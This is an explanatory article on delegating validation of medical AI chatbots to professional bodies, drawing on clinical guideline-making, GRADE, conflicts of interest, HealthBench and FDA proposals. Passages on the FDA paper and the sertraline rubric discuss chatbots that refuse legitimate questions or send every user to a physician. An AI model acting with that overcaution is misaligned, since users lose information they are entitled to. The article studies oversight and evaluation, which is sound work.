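# Delegating AI validation to professional bodies: what clinical guideline-making teaches

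## What does it mean to delegate AI validation to a professional body?

A professional body represents the members of a profession or sets standards for them, as a bar association does for lawyers. Medicine has many, including specialty societies, which each cover one branch such as cardiology or psychiatry. For decades these societies have published clinical practice guidelines, in which panels of experts recommend how to test or treat patients. AI laboratories, regulators and medical associations are now considering whether such bodies should also validate AI systems, which means judging by stated criteria whether a system behaves acceptably for a stated use. Guideline-making is the closest these bodies have to a track record for this work, and researchers have studied it in some detail.

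Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its chatbot answers questions about medicines acceptably. One user writes that she has taken sertraline, an antidepressant, for two years, feels well and wants to stop. The chatbot could only tell her to speak to her prescriber. It could also explain that people usually reduce the dose in steps, because stopping abruptly can cause dizziness and other symptoms, and describe what a gradual reduction looks like. The laboratory's engineers do not know which answer is acceptable, so they ask a psychiatric society to decide.

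*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) contrasts chatbots with the risk calculators that doctors have long used, whose predictions developers could check against outcomes already in the data. A chatbot writes a paragraph, and there is no single correct paragraph to compare it with, so clinicians have to read it and judge whether it is correct, complete and safe.

### Five tasks under one word

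"Decide" could mean several jobs. The society could write the criteria, usually as a rubric, a list of points for scoring each answer. It could supply psychiatrists to do the scoring. It could run the tests by choosing the questions, putting them to the model and collecting the replies. It could certify the result by publishing a verdict under its own name that the chatbot passes. And it could monitor the chatbot after release.

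Writing the criteria gives a professional body the most authority, though it looks like preparatory work. The body decides, for example, whether "speak to your prescriber" earns full marks or counts as an evasion, and everyone who later uses the rubric applies that decision. Certification gives the body more visible authority, because hospitals and users will rely on its name, and a laboratory that has promised to wait for its verdict cannot release without it. Running the tests is mostly labour if someone else has set the protocol. Monitoring gives the body power over the product only if it can withdraw its verdict as well as send reports.

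How much a professional society decides by supplying graders depends on the rubric. Graders merely apply a precise rubric, but if they must judge whether an answer is "safe", their interpretation becomes the standard. A laboratory might save money by using an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, but the choice of grader can change the result considerably. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that replacing an expert panel with one such judge to rate clinical texts changed the preferred text in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons. Two human panels would presumably disagree on some of those pairs too, so the figure does not measure the AI judge's error alone. Still, it means that a laboratory that uses a society's rubric but picks its own grader has kept much of the decision.

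The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar division of work. It is asking whether outside parties could support benchmarking, maintain test datasets, conduct parts of an assessment or act as expert adjudicators, according to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). None of these roles includes deciding whether a device can go on the market.

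### Principal and agent

When the society accepts any of these tasks, it becomes what economists call an agent, a party that acts on behalf of another, the principal. Delegation gets difficult when the agent knows more than the principal and may also want something different, because the principal then cannot easily tell sound work from self-serving work. The laboratory, as principal, could take the society's advice if the two shared all the same aims. It could also manage different aims if its engineers understood psychiatry as well as the psychiatrists, because they could check the work and send back any faulty parts.

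Suppose the society's rubric fails every answer that describes a dose reduction without sending the user to a physician. The rule may reflect a real danger, since some patients relapse when they stop. It may also reflect psychiatrists' interest in keeping control of such decisions. The laboratory cannot tell from the rule alone. Economists call this problem hidden information. They distinguish it from hidden action, where the principal cannot observe the agent's effort, as when the laboratory pays forty psychiatrists to read 500 answers and cannot know who skimmed. Physicians clearly care how the public ranks AI against them. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reported that the American Medical Association (AMA) and five specialty societies had objected to portrayals of AI as smarter than physicians.

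The textbook principal-agent model fits this case badly because it has only one principal. The laboratory pays for the verdict, but patients and clinicians rely on it, and the laboratory wants a favourable verdict as well as an accurate one. The standard way to align an agent with its principal is to tie the agent's reward to what the principal wants. With the laboratory paying, that would produce a validator that passes everything. A regulator that delegates has less of this problem, though its knowledge gap is just as wide. The society is also already an agent of its members, who elect its leaders and pay dues.

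The obvious reason to delegate is expertise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators can require evaluations but rarely have the specialist knowledge to design the criteria. The paper comes from a team that assembles networks of experts for this purpose and so has an interest in the claim, but the claim is hard to dispute on a question like how a patient should stop taking sertraline.

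Delegation also separates validation from the developer. In June 2025 the AMA adopted a policy on "explainable" AI, meaning AI that explains how it reached an output in terms a qualified person can interpret and act on. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that, under the policy, only independent third parties, such as regulators or the appropriate specialty societies, and not the developer, should decide whether a system qualifies. The policy covers only explainability. A year later, the AMA resolved to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for validating AI that supports clinical decisions, according to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026). The AMA is itself a physicians' organisation recommending a role for such organisations.

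Societies also have a good deal of legitimacy. Clinicians already treat guidelines as professional standards, and so do AI developers. *Position* (2026), a critique of how developers train and test medical AI, notes that many medical language models are trained on text that includes guidelines, and that the AMEGA benchmark scores models on how well they follow guidelines. A laboratory that uses AMEGA therefore takes part of its criteria from guideline panels, even though it never asked them to write any.

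Legitimacy also creates a risk separate from the agent's private aims. The society's name may be used to endorse things it didn't test, so that a verdict on an AI's answers to adults' questions about antidepressants is presented as "approved by psychiatrists" on a page about children's sleep. If a user comes to harm, the laboratory can point to the certificate and the society can point to the limits of what it examined, unless they have agreed beforehand who is responsible for what.

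### How a guideline comes about

A guideline starts with a topic, which the professional body's leadership usually chooses. Under the American College of Rheumatology's *Policy and Procedure Manual for Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2023), the board of directors approves and funds a topic before the college calls for letters of interest.

The next step is to recruit the panel, the group that weighs the evidence and votes. McMaster University's *Guideline Development Checklist Glossary of Terms* assigns this task to an oversight committee, which also chooses among proposed topics and approves the finished guideline. The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline makers, wants panels to include health professionals, methodologists, topic experts and patients, according to MAGICapp's *Standards from GIN (Guideline International Network)*. At the World Health Organization (WHO),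 staff collect declarations of interests from prospective members at this stage, a task that *Summary of the WHO guideline development process* lists before the framing of questions.

The questions follow a template called PICO (population, intervention, comparison and outcome), which *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail. For sertraline, one question might be whether, in adults who have taken the drug for over a year, reducing the dose gradually leads to fewer withdrawal symptoms than stopping abruptly. Reviewers then carry out a systematic review, in which they search for all the relevant studies using a method they fixed in advance.

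Panels commonly rate what the review finds with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 110 organisations endorse. As Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, explain it, GRADE involves two separate judgements. The first is certainty: how far the panel can trust the estimate of an effect, on a scale of high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Raters then mark the evidence down for any of five faults:

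- risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies;
- imprecision, where few patients or events leave a wide range of possible effects;
- inconsistency between studies;
- indirectness, where the patients or outcomes studied differ from those in question;
- publication bias, where unfavourable results have stayed in the drawer.

WHO reviewers used the scale to rate evidence on baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for severe COVID-19. From four trials with 10,815 patients, they estimated 110 deaths per 1,000 patients with the drug and 130 without it, or 20 fewer (95% confidence interval 8 to 30 fewer). They rated the certainty of that finding high, but rated certainty about the drug's effect on the need for mechanical ventilation only moderate because the estimate was imprecise.

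The second judgement is the strength of the recommendation, which involves values. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) explain that a panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional, or weak, recommendation when the balance is less clear. A strong recommendation implies that almost every informed patient would choose the same option, while a weak one implies that most would but a minority with different priorities would not. Lima and colleagues regard a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence as a warning sign, with exceptions for cases such as life-threatening illness.

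The panel then drafts its recommendations and agrees on them, often by vote. The Guidelines International Network standards call for developers to settle how they will reach consensus, and any approval by the sponsor, before the work begins. In WHO's procedure (WHO, 2025), external review follows the drafting. The guideline then needs a director's clearance, a final decision by a standing review committee and a further executive clearance before publication. At most US specialty societies the board makes the final decision, which some researchers regard as a source of bias in itself.

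Updating is the weak point of clinical guideline-making. In 2021 the European Society of Cardiology did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, for one common form of heart failure. Trials published very shortly after the panel's cut-off date showed with high certainty that the drugs keep such patients out of hospital. Lima and colleagues found that the advice had not changed by February 2023.

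Each step has a counterpart in the validation of the medicines chatbot.

| Step in a guideline | Counterpart for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Which uses and users the verdict covers, such as adults asking about antidepressants |
| Choice of panel | Who writes the rubric and who grades |
| Evidence review | Existing research on the medicines, plus new tests of the model's answers |
| Grading of certainty | How well the tests support a conclusion about real use |
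| Draft | Rubric, pass mark and proposed verdict, with reasons |
| Vote | Pass, fail, or pass for some uses only |
| Board approval | The society's leaders accept or block the verdict |
| Publication | Verdict, rubric and results, with the model version |
| Update | A new test when the model or the medicine changes |

### Where the comparison holds

AI validation and clinical guideline-making share a central difficulty. Experts must turn inconclusive evidence into a rule for other people to follow, which requires judging which harms and benefits matter most. Deciding how much risk to accept so that a chatbot can be useful to someone coming off sertraline is similar to the decisions guideline panels make all the time. The faults in evidence that GRADE lists also apply to AI testing with little change. Fifty test questions give an imprecise result, results on questions written by psychiatrists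 are indirect evidence of how a chatbot handles questions from worried patients, and a laboratory that shares only its better test runs creates publication bias.

Physician exams offer a rival model to guideline-making. In August 2026 the FDA raised the idea of a "competency assessment" for generative AI devices, inspired by how physicians are trained and examined. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's suggestion that a device might have to match a median clinician, or a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care. But someone has to choose that panel and turn its disagreements into a consensus, so the exam model depends on the same kind of judgement that guideline panels make.

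In other ways, AI validation is less like guideline-making. A guideline panel mostly reads trials that other people ran, whereas a validator has to produce much of its own evidence. A guideline usually compares options from several sources, while a validation concerns one company's product, often at that company's request. Guidelines on a single patented drug come closest to this. Models also change faster than treatments. Finally, guidelines set generic standards. *Position* points out that they simplify, and that clinicians routinely reconcile them with newer evidence and their own experience. A person alone with a chatbot has no clinician to do this, and a rubric copied from a guideline could mark down an answer that departs from it for good reason.

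Lima and colleagues warn against surrogate outcomes, such as a better oxygen reading, which patients would not care about if nothing else improved. A rubric score for a chatbot's answers is also a surrogate. The outcome that matters is whether the woman on sertraline stops the drug safely, which a panel cannot learn by grading her chatbot's prose.

The comparison is even weaker outside medicine. A bar association judging a legal chatbot could follow most of the steps in the table, but it would have no randomised trials to grade, so its verdict would depend more on the panel's opinion.

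### Conflict of interest

Each of these steps gives someone an opportunity to bias the result. This danger is usually called conflict of interest, but definitions differ on whether the interest must actually affect judgement or only risk doing so. Lima and colleagues adopt a definition under which a conflict exists when a past, current or expected interest creates a significant risk of improperly influencing someone's judgement. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a secondary interest that does unduly influence judgement. That definition is unworkable as a rule, because anyone declaring a conflict would have to admit to being biased. The risk-based definition is better. Under it, saying that a panellist has a conflict describes her situation and does not accuse her of wrongdoing, which people tend to forget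 during a dispute.

A financial conflict arises from payments, shares, grants or employment. A psychiatrist who consults for the laboratory or for its competitor has one. An intellectual conflict arises from a person's published work or stated position. Norris and colleagues cite a definition based on academic activity that could attach someone to a point of view, and they add that such interests are appropriate in themselves. The researcher who has spent ten years arguing for very slow reduction of antidepressants has an intellectual conflict over the sertraline rubric. She may be right, and she may also know more about the question than anyone else in the society.

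An organisational conflict belongs to the body itself and comes from its income or its duty to its members. Lima and colleagues describe a framework that includes direct financial gain to an institution and gain from an increase in the services it provides. Bodies with such interests often pay for clinical guidelines. Norris and colleagues report that specialty societies funded 40.9% of the guidelines in a large US database and professional associations funded another 17.4%. They note that a sponsor may be able to influence the topic, how evidence is handled, how it is turned into recommendations, and how the result is disseminated. A panellist with a conflict can recuse themselves by leaving the discussion and the vote, but a society cannot do the same while it appoints the panel and its board approves the verdict.

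## Who judges AI behaviour in professional fields now?

AI laboratories seldom ask a professional body to judge their models' behaviour. They usually hire individual professionals and combine the opinions themselves, which avoids the professional body's organisational conflict of interest but leaves the laboratory's own. Professional bodies have mostly written policies and guidance for their members, although radiologists have begun to monitor AI in hospitals. The FDA is considering a formal role for outside experts and has received conflicting advice on its proposal.

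### Laboratories that hire individual professionals

The best-documented case is HealthBench, a test of how language models answer health questions. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). It consists of 5,000 conversations, some generated by language models and some written by people trying to expose a model's weaknesses. The tested model must answer the last message in each conversation. Each conversation has its own rubric, and the rubrics together contain 48,562 different criteria, each worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points.

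A physician writing a rubric for replies to the woman who wants to stop sertraline might award 8 points for explaining gradual dose reduction, 5 for describing withdrawal symptoms and 7 for suggesting that she contact her prescriber, and deduct 10 for telling her that she can safely stop at once. The best possible score is 20, so a reply that only refers her to her prescriber earns 7 of 20 points, or 35%. If the physician had instead given the referral 10 points and the other two items 2 each, the same reply would score 10 of 14, or 71%. The two rubrics contain the same medical facts but reflect different judgements about how much a chatbot should tell a patient.

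OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, rather than a physician, grades the tested model's replies, checking them against one criterion at a time. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with that of physicians on a small set of criteria and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. That result depends on how often the physicians disagreed as well as on GPT-4.1's skill as a grader.

That small set of 34 criteria is the nearest thing in HealthBench to a panel's vote. OpenAI attached one of these criteria to a conversation only if a majority of the physicians reviewing that conversation agreed that it applied. The great majority of HealthBench's criteria did not go through this check, so one of them could express a single physician's view of how freely a chatbot should discuss dose reduction and still count towards every model's score. OpenAI published the conversations and rubrics,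 so outsiders can look for such criteria and challenge them.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported working with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. They advised on how ChatGPT should answer people who show signs of psychosis or mania, mention suicide or self-harm, or have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated the models' answers. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

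The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance, which these percentages don't show. Suppose they rated each answer either acceptable or unacceptable. If they called half the answers acceptable, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and 74% would be about midway between chance and perfect agreement. If they called 80% acceptable, guessing at that rate would produce 68% agreement, and 74% would be barely better. Either way, the verdict on a fair number of answers to people in crisis depended on which clinician read them.

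A guideline panel that split like this would discuss the matter and vote, and a careful one would publish the dissent. OpenAI consulted the clinicians, then defined desirable and undesirable behaviour itself.

OpenAI has continued to work this way. When it launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot's health feature, in January 2026, it reported that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times. Anthropic has moved slightly closer to relying on an outside body. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025), it announced that the International Association for Suicide Prevention was convening clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience to advise on how its model Claude should handle conversations about suicide. Anthropic still decides how to use this advice on criteria.

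The laboratory chooses and pays the clinicians, sets the questions, decides what to publish, and can stop calling on those whose ratings it finds unhelpful. The problem is the clinicians' position, and none of this suggests that they are careless or dishonest. A psychiatrist who thinks the laboratory has misused her ratings can resign, but she cannot withdraw the verdict, which belongs to the laboratory. The company that sells the model is therefore also its validator, since it makes the judgement and answers for it.

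A society that took the laboratory's money would have some of the same problems, but it would also have a reputation to lose, its own conflict-of-interest rules, and members who could object in public. Hired individuals, however, can start quickly and don't answer to a membership that wants its scope of work protected, and a group drawn from 60 countries knows more kinds of health system than a national society does.

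### Law, accountancy and engineering

OpenAI has applied the same method outside medicine. For GDPval (2025), a test of economically useful work, experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and mechanical engineers, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other members of the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. This makes it harder for graders to favour their own profession. But the comparison only measures whether the model's work is as good as the expert's, so a model's legal brief might match a lawyer's even if neither is fit to file.

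Law also has an evaluator that does not build the models. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, worked with law firms on the *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025), which compared commercial legal tools with human lawyers on tasks such as summarising documents. However, the vendors chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew its product before publication, so readers could not learn how it had done. GRADE raters would recognise this as publication bias, and it would be just as damaging in a professional society's validation if the laboratory could withdraw after seeing its results.

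### The American Medical Association

The AMA's 2025 policy on explainable AI calls for independent third parties, rather than developers, to judge whether a tool is explainable. Robeznieks reports that the policy also calls for explainable tools to be the norm in clinical care, with rare and justified exceptions. Under the policy, an explanation does not replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials, and a developer's intellectual property concerns do not override a patient's right to transparency.

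A specialty society taking on this work would first have to decide how to test whether physicians can use an explanation. It could show cardiologists a tool's outputs, some of them wrong, along with the tool's explanations, and see whether the explanations help them catch the errors. The AMA's policy names the judges but doesn't prescribe a test or settle what they would measure. The AMA council that studied the subject admitted that "the concept of explainability is hard to explain", and delegates asked the AMA to develop definitions of key terms with other experts.

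In June 2026, the AMA resolved to develop standards with societies, regulators and AI developers. The AMA says these will cover how a decision-support tool attributes its evidence and how others evaluate and validate the tool. Henry reports that the council behind the policy wanted AI systems to follow the practices of evidence-based medicine, including grading evidence. A tool that recommended slowly reducing an antidepressant might then have to disclose whether the advice rests on trials or on expert opinion.

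Developers take part in this process, though the 2025 policy bars them from ruling on their own claims of explainability. They can contribute technical knowledge while others make the decision. But taking part may benefit developers more than it appears to, because it lets them help set the criteria.

The AMA was most specific about the AI tools that health insurers use when they refuse to pay for care. Henry reports that the AMA wants these tools audited at least once a year, and again whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially. That is a sensible rule for any AI system whose maker keeps updating it. For the decision-support tools that physicians use themselves, the AMA commits only to developing standards with others, encouraging training and monitoring best practices. The AMA may be stricter about insurers' tools because denied claims are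 the more urgent problem, but those tools are also the ones that cost physicians money.

Delegates also directed the AMA to seek laws requiring AI that diagnoses or prescribes, even partly on its own, to work at the direction of the treating physician and have auditable data on its safety and efficacy. A society that validates such a tool under this policy can examine the data impartially, but it has less freedom to find that the tool is safe without the physician.

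The AMA has also convened an AI Specialty Collaborative of 21 medical societies and associations. Its main product for physicians choosing software is the AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), written with Manatt Health, a legal and consulting business whose clients come from across the health industry. The guide is organised around five subjects:

- what the tool is for and who should use it;
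- whether its training and validation data resemble the physician's own patients;
- its risks and how the maker reduces them;
- how well it performs;
- how it fits into daily work, and who monitors it afterwards.

Much of the advice is concrete, such as that physicians should be wary of a maker that calls a tool "validated" without explaining how, or that claims "no notable biases" without results for separate groups of patients. The contributing specialists add examples from their own fields. In emergency medicine, a triage tool should miss few serious cases, even if that means more false alarms. In nuclear cardiology, developers should compare a tool with invasive tests of the coronary arteries. In psychiatry, the questions about a chatbot are what happens when a user unexpectedly reveals suicidal thoughts, and whether clinicians helped to develop and test the safeguards.

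These are the questions a validator would ask, but the societies do not answer them for any product. The AMA disclaims any endorsement, and its guide "does not define what constitutes appropriate risk-taking" in a given clinic, leaving that to the physician. She mostly has to rely on a model card, a standard summary of a tool's purpose, data, performance and limits that usually comes from the developer. A family doctor can notice that a model card omits children, but she cannot run the tool on a thousand children to find out how well it works for them. Leaving the decision with her respects local knowledge and protects the societies from blame, but thousands of practices then repeat the same enquiry with less information than one well-funded panel could obtain.

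According to the AMA's guide, a tool that the FDA has cleared as substantially equivalent to one already on the market is "likely safe", but the physician must still investigate it carefully because clearance does not always require clinical testing.

### The American College of Radiology

Radiology has gone further, partly because its AI is easier to check. Many of its tools look for one thing, such as bleeding in the brain, and move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads the scan, so her report can be compared with the AI's output, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has no human answer to compare it with.

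The American College of Radiology (ACR), which says it represents more than 40,000 physicians as well as medical physicists (ACR, 2025), uses this advantage in a registry called Assess-AI. Participating hospitals and practices contribute AI results and information from radiologists' reports so that they can see where the two differ and whether a tool is getting worse. A second programme, ARCH-AI, recognises facilities that manage AI well. To qualify, a facility needs, among other things, a group responsible for AI, an inventory of its algorithms and a way of monitoring them. This recognition gives patients some assurance that someone is monitoring the software, but it is not a judgement of the software itself.

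In comments to the FDA on how devices perform in practice, the American College of Radiology promoted its Data Science Institute's programmes and stressed local acceptance testing, in which a hospital checks a tool on site before relying on it. Such testing suits narrow tools whose accuracy changes with the scanner or the patients. It would be hard to repeat for a chatbot that people use at home, where no hospital can check it.

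The college has also started to write rules for the field. In May 2026 its council approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, written jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026). A practice parameter is the college's version of a guideline and describes how its members should do their work.

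### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, would give outside experts a larger role. It is far from being law, since the agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what it discusses. According to the law firm Covington's alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

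The proposal also covers only medical devices, and Covington's lawyers note that the FDA did not clarify which uses of generative AI count as devices. MedTech Dive reported that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature to an over-the-counter product in 2024 and maintained that no premarket submission was needed. A general chatbot that answers a question about sertraline might also fall outside FDA review, which would leave the developer's own testing as the main check.

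For products that qualify, the FDA would first assess risk, based on how independently the product acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose carries a lot, even though it is also only information. The FDA considers such advice just as directive when the product adds "talk to your doctor".

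In the sertraline rubric, a psychiatric society might want to reward a chatbot for sending every user to a physician. The FDA would treat unnecessary referral as a harm in itself. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms the agency has in mind: unneeded care, strain on resources, anxious patients and a loss of trust. A product that refuses too many legitimate questions would also lose marks. A regulator with this view would have grounds to send back a rubric that always gives the most cautious answer the highest score.

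The FDA borrows the competency assessment from medical training for a practical reason. Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but the FDA says that for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Medical examiners have the same difficulty. They cannot test a new doctor on every patient she will meet, so they test a selection of skills, supervise her practice and check on her later.

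The first stage would be benchmarking, meaning a large number of tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, and each maker would use those that fit its product. Three concern safety: recognising an emergency, staying within the intended use even when users try to manipulate the product, and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication. Two more test whether results hold up across changes in wording and across groups of patients. The last applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The FDA would test the finished product as users will encounter it, not just the language model inside it.

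The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check whether those results survive contact with real practice. The options, from least to most demanding, are:

- running the product on records of real patients;
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside clinicians who never see its output;
- consultations with actors playing patients;
- review of real cases by clinicians;
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

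The last might not be necessary for every product. Even so, this goes further than HealthBench, which scores single replies to conversations that are mostly invented. The actors could at least react to what the chatbot tells them.

The agency suggests two benchmarks, the median clinician and the consensus of a panel, which could lead to opposite verdicts. If most clinicians forget to mention withdrawal symptoms, a chatbot that also omits them matches the median clinician but fails a panel that expects the warning. A specialty society would presumably prefer the panel's standard, which it is better placed to define, while makers may prefer the median.

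### Where outside experts would come in

The FDA is considering outside roles that range from keeping test sets to adjudicating, and these might continue after approval. Arnold & Porter report that the agency also asks how to divide monitoring after release among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies. Professional societies would have competition for this work, since the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has promoted independent laboratories for testing medical AI.

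Maintaining test sets may be the most useful of these jobs. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memorised answers. Innolitics reports that the FDA lists two weaknesses of public benchmarks: this problem, called contamination, and saturation, which occurs when most products score too highly for the test to separate them. HealthBench is public, so it is exposed to both. A society could keep its questions secret, replace them regularly and give every product the same examination, so that regulators could compare scores across companies. But a poorly chosen set of questions would distort every product's score.

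Innolitics reports that the agency wants adjudicators, including AI judges, to be independent of both the company seeking approval and the developer of the underlying model. That would exclude the arrangement in HealthBench, where an OpenAI model grades OpenAI's models. But Hall Render's lawyers describe a process in which the company would specify the adjudicators, rubrics and pass marks in advance. This would stop the company from replacing a strict grader after a bad result, but not from choosing a lenient one at the start. If a professional society appointed the adjudicators, the company could not choose lenient ones, although the society's own interests would then matter more.

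The FDA suggests that rubrics be grounded in clinical guidelines or validated by experts. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria are supposed to follow from a product's design requirements, but the FDA did not discuss how developers should write those requirements for a product whose answers vary. She says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. For the medicines chatbot, the requirement might be that an adult who wants to stop an antidepressant learns enough to do so safely. Unless someone settles the requirement first, a professional society and a developer can both apply the rubric faithfully and still disagree about its purpose.

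The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' author strongly favours this trade because it would save companies money before they have any revenue and would catch failures that early studies miss. He advises such companies and had proposed the idea to the FDA himself. Lenz is more sceptical that it will happen, because in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to make the same trade for other devices. If the FDA did make it, independent clinicians might review samples of real conversations for as long as the product was on sale. A society would need permanent staff for that, whereas a guideline panel can disband after publication.

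Any outside validator would have less information than the regulator. The FDA suggests that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily file confidential details with it, such as known failures, the origin of training data and promises to give notice of updates. According to Hall Render, these files would go directly to the agency, without disclosure to each company that builds on the model. A psychiatric society that tested a chatbot built on the model might not see them either, and might not know that the model had changed since its last test.

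### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, published by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The number is only a sign of interest, because organisations with money at stake are the most likely to comment.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the comparison with doctors. It asks for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions, and opposes broad claims of "competency" that might suggest human-like ability. Its members include device manufacturers and developers of general-purpose models, so it has a commercial reason to want narrower tests, but it also has a good point. A physician who passes her examinations can usually be trusted with related problems that the examinations didn't cover. There is less reason to assume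 this of a chatbot, so a certificate of general competence could mislead the people who rely on it.

The Chamber also wants industry and standards bodies to develop the evaluation standards with the FDA. It mentions clinical stakeholders as partners in setting risk criteria, and it asks the agency to count the harm of excessive referrals as well as missed ones. The FDA had raised the possibility of automatically treating products for patients as riskier than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber argues against this, but the FDA's concern seems stronger for someone using a chatbot alone.

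Health care provider groups urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A year earlier, the AMA had insisted that developers should not decide whether their own products are explainable. The two demands, though they seem opposed, can be reconciled if the maker pays for the testing and bears the liability while someone else judges the product. But providers who want to keep liability away from clinicians may be less eager for a medical society to certify products, because that could shift some liability back to clinicians.

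The AMA called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. Leaders of the ACR's Data Science Institute had presented radiology's views at the FDA advisory meeting behind the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, in a much earlier round of comments, the ACR told the FDA to update its approval pathways for generative AI, while AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the agency's existing powers sufficient.

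### Who does which task

The table sorts these schemes by the five tasks of validation. A dash means the scheme omits the task or assigns it to no one.

| Scheme | Writes criteria | Grades | Runs tests | Certifies | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Hired physicians | AI judge | OpenAI, or anyone who uses the public test | – | – |
| OpenAI's work on distress | OpenAI, advised by hired clinicians | Hired clinicians | OpenAI | – | OpenAI |
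| Anthropic's work on suicide | Anthropic, advised by an outside association | – | – | – | – |
| GDPval | Hired professionals, who write the tasks | Other hired professionals | OpenAI | – | – |
| Vals legal report | Vals AI with law firms | Vals AI | Vals AI | – | – |
| AMA policy on explainability | – | – | – | Regulators or specialty societies | – |
| AMA policy on evidence | AMA with societies, regulators and developers | – | – | – | – |
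| AMA guide | AMA and specialty societies, as questions | The individual physician | Mostly the developer | – | Developer, practice or both |
| ACR programmes | ACR | – | Hospitals and practices | ACR, for facilities only | Hospitals and practices, through the ACR's registry |
| FDA discussion paper | The company, using guidelines or experts | Independent experts or an AI judge | The company, perhaps with third parties | FDA | The company, perhaps with societies and others |

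No professional body in these schemes currently publishes a verdict that a chatbot's answers are acceptable. The AMA wants specialty societies to do something similar for explainability but has not arranged for it. The ACR certifies facilities rather than chatbot answers. If the FDA's ideas became policy, the agency would keep certification and could leave a society with only the grading.

A professional society that wants more influence than that can act without waiting for the FDA. Rubric writers already draw on guidelines, so a psychiatric society could publish guidance now on what an AI system should tell someone who wants to stop an antidepressant. AI laboratories, hired clinicians and regulators would have a common text that they could either start from or reject with reasons.

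## How common are conflicts of interest on guideline panels, and does disclosure reveal them?

Roughly half of guideline authors have a financial conflict of interest, and their declarations don't reliably show which ones do. Societies usually ask panellists to declare their financial ties and then publish the declarations so that readers can judge for themselves. If a psychiatric society wrote guidance on how AI systems should discuss stopping an antidepressant, it would recruit its panel from psychiatrists who study and prescribe these drugs. Drug companies pay many of these psychiatrists to give advice, speak at events or run trials.

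### How researchers check a declaration

Researchers look up each guideline author in a register of industry payments and compare the entries with what the author declared. In the United States they use Open Payments, a public database run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies must report what they give to physicians, so the record does not depend on a physician's memory or honesty.

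In 2026, companies must report any single payment of $13.82 or more, and smaller payments once they total more than $138.13 for one recipient in a year, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. The database covers general payments (such as meals, travel and consulting fees), research payments, and ownership stakes in the reporting companies. For 2025, CMS published 17.07 million records totaling $14.67 billion.

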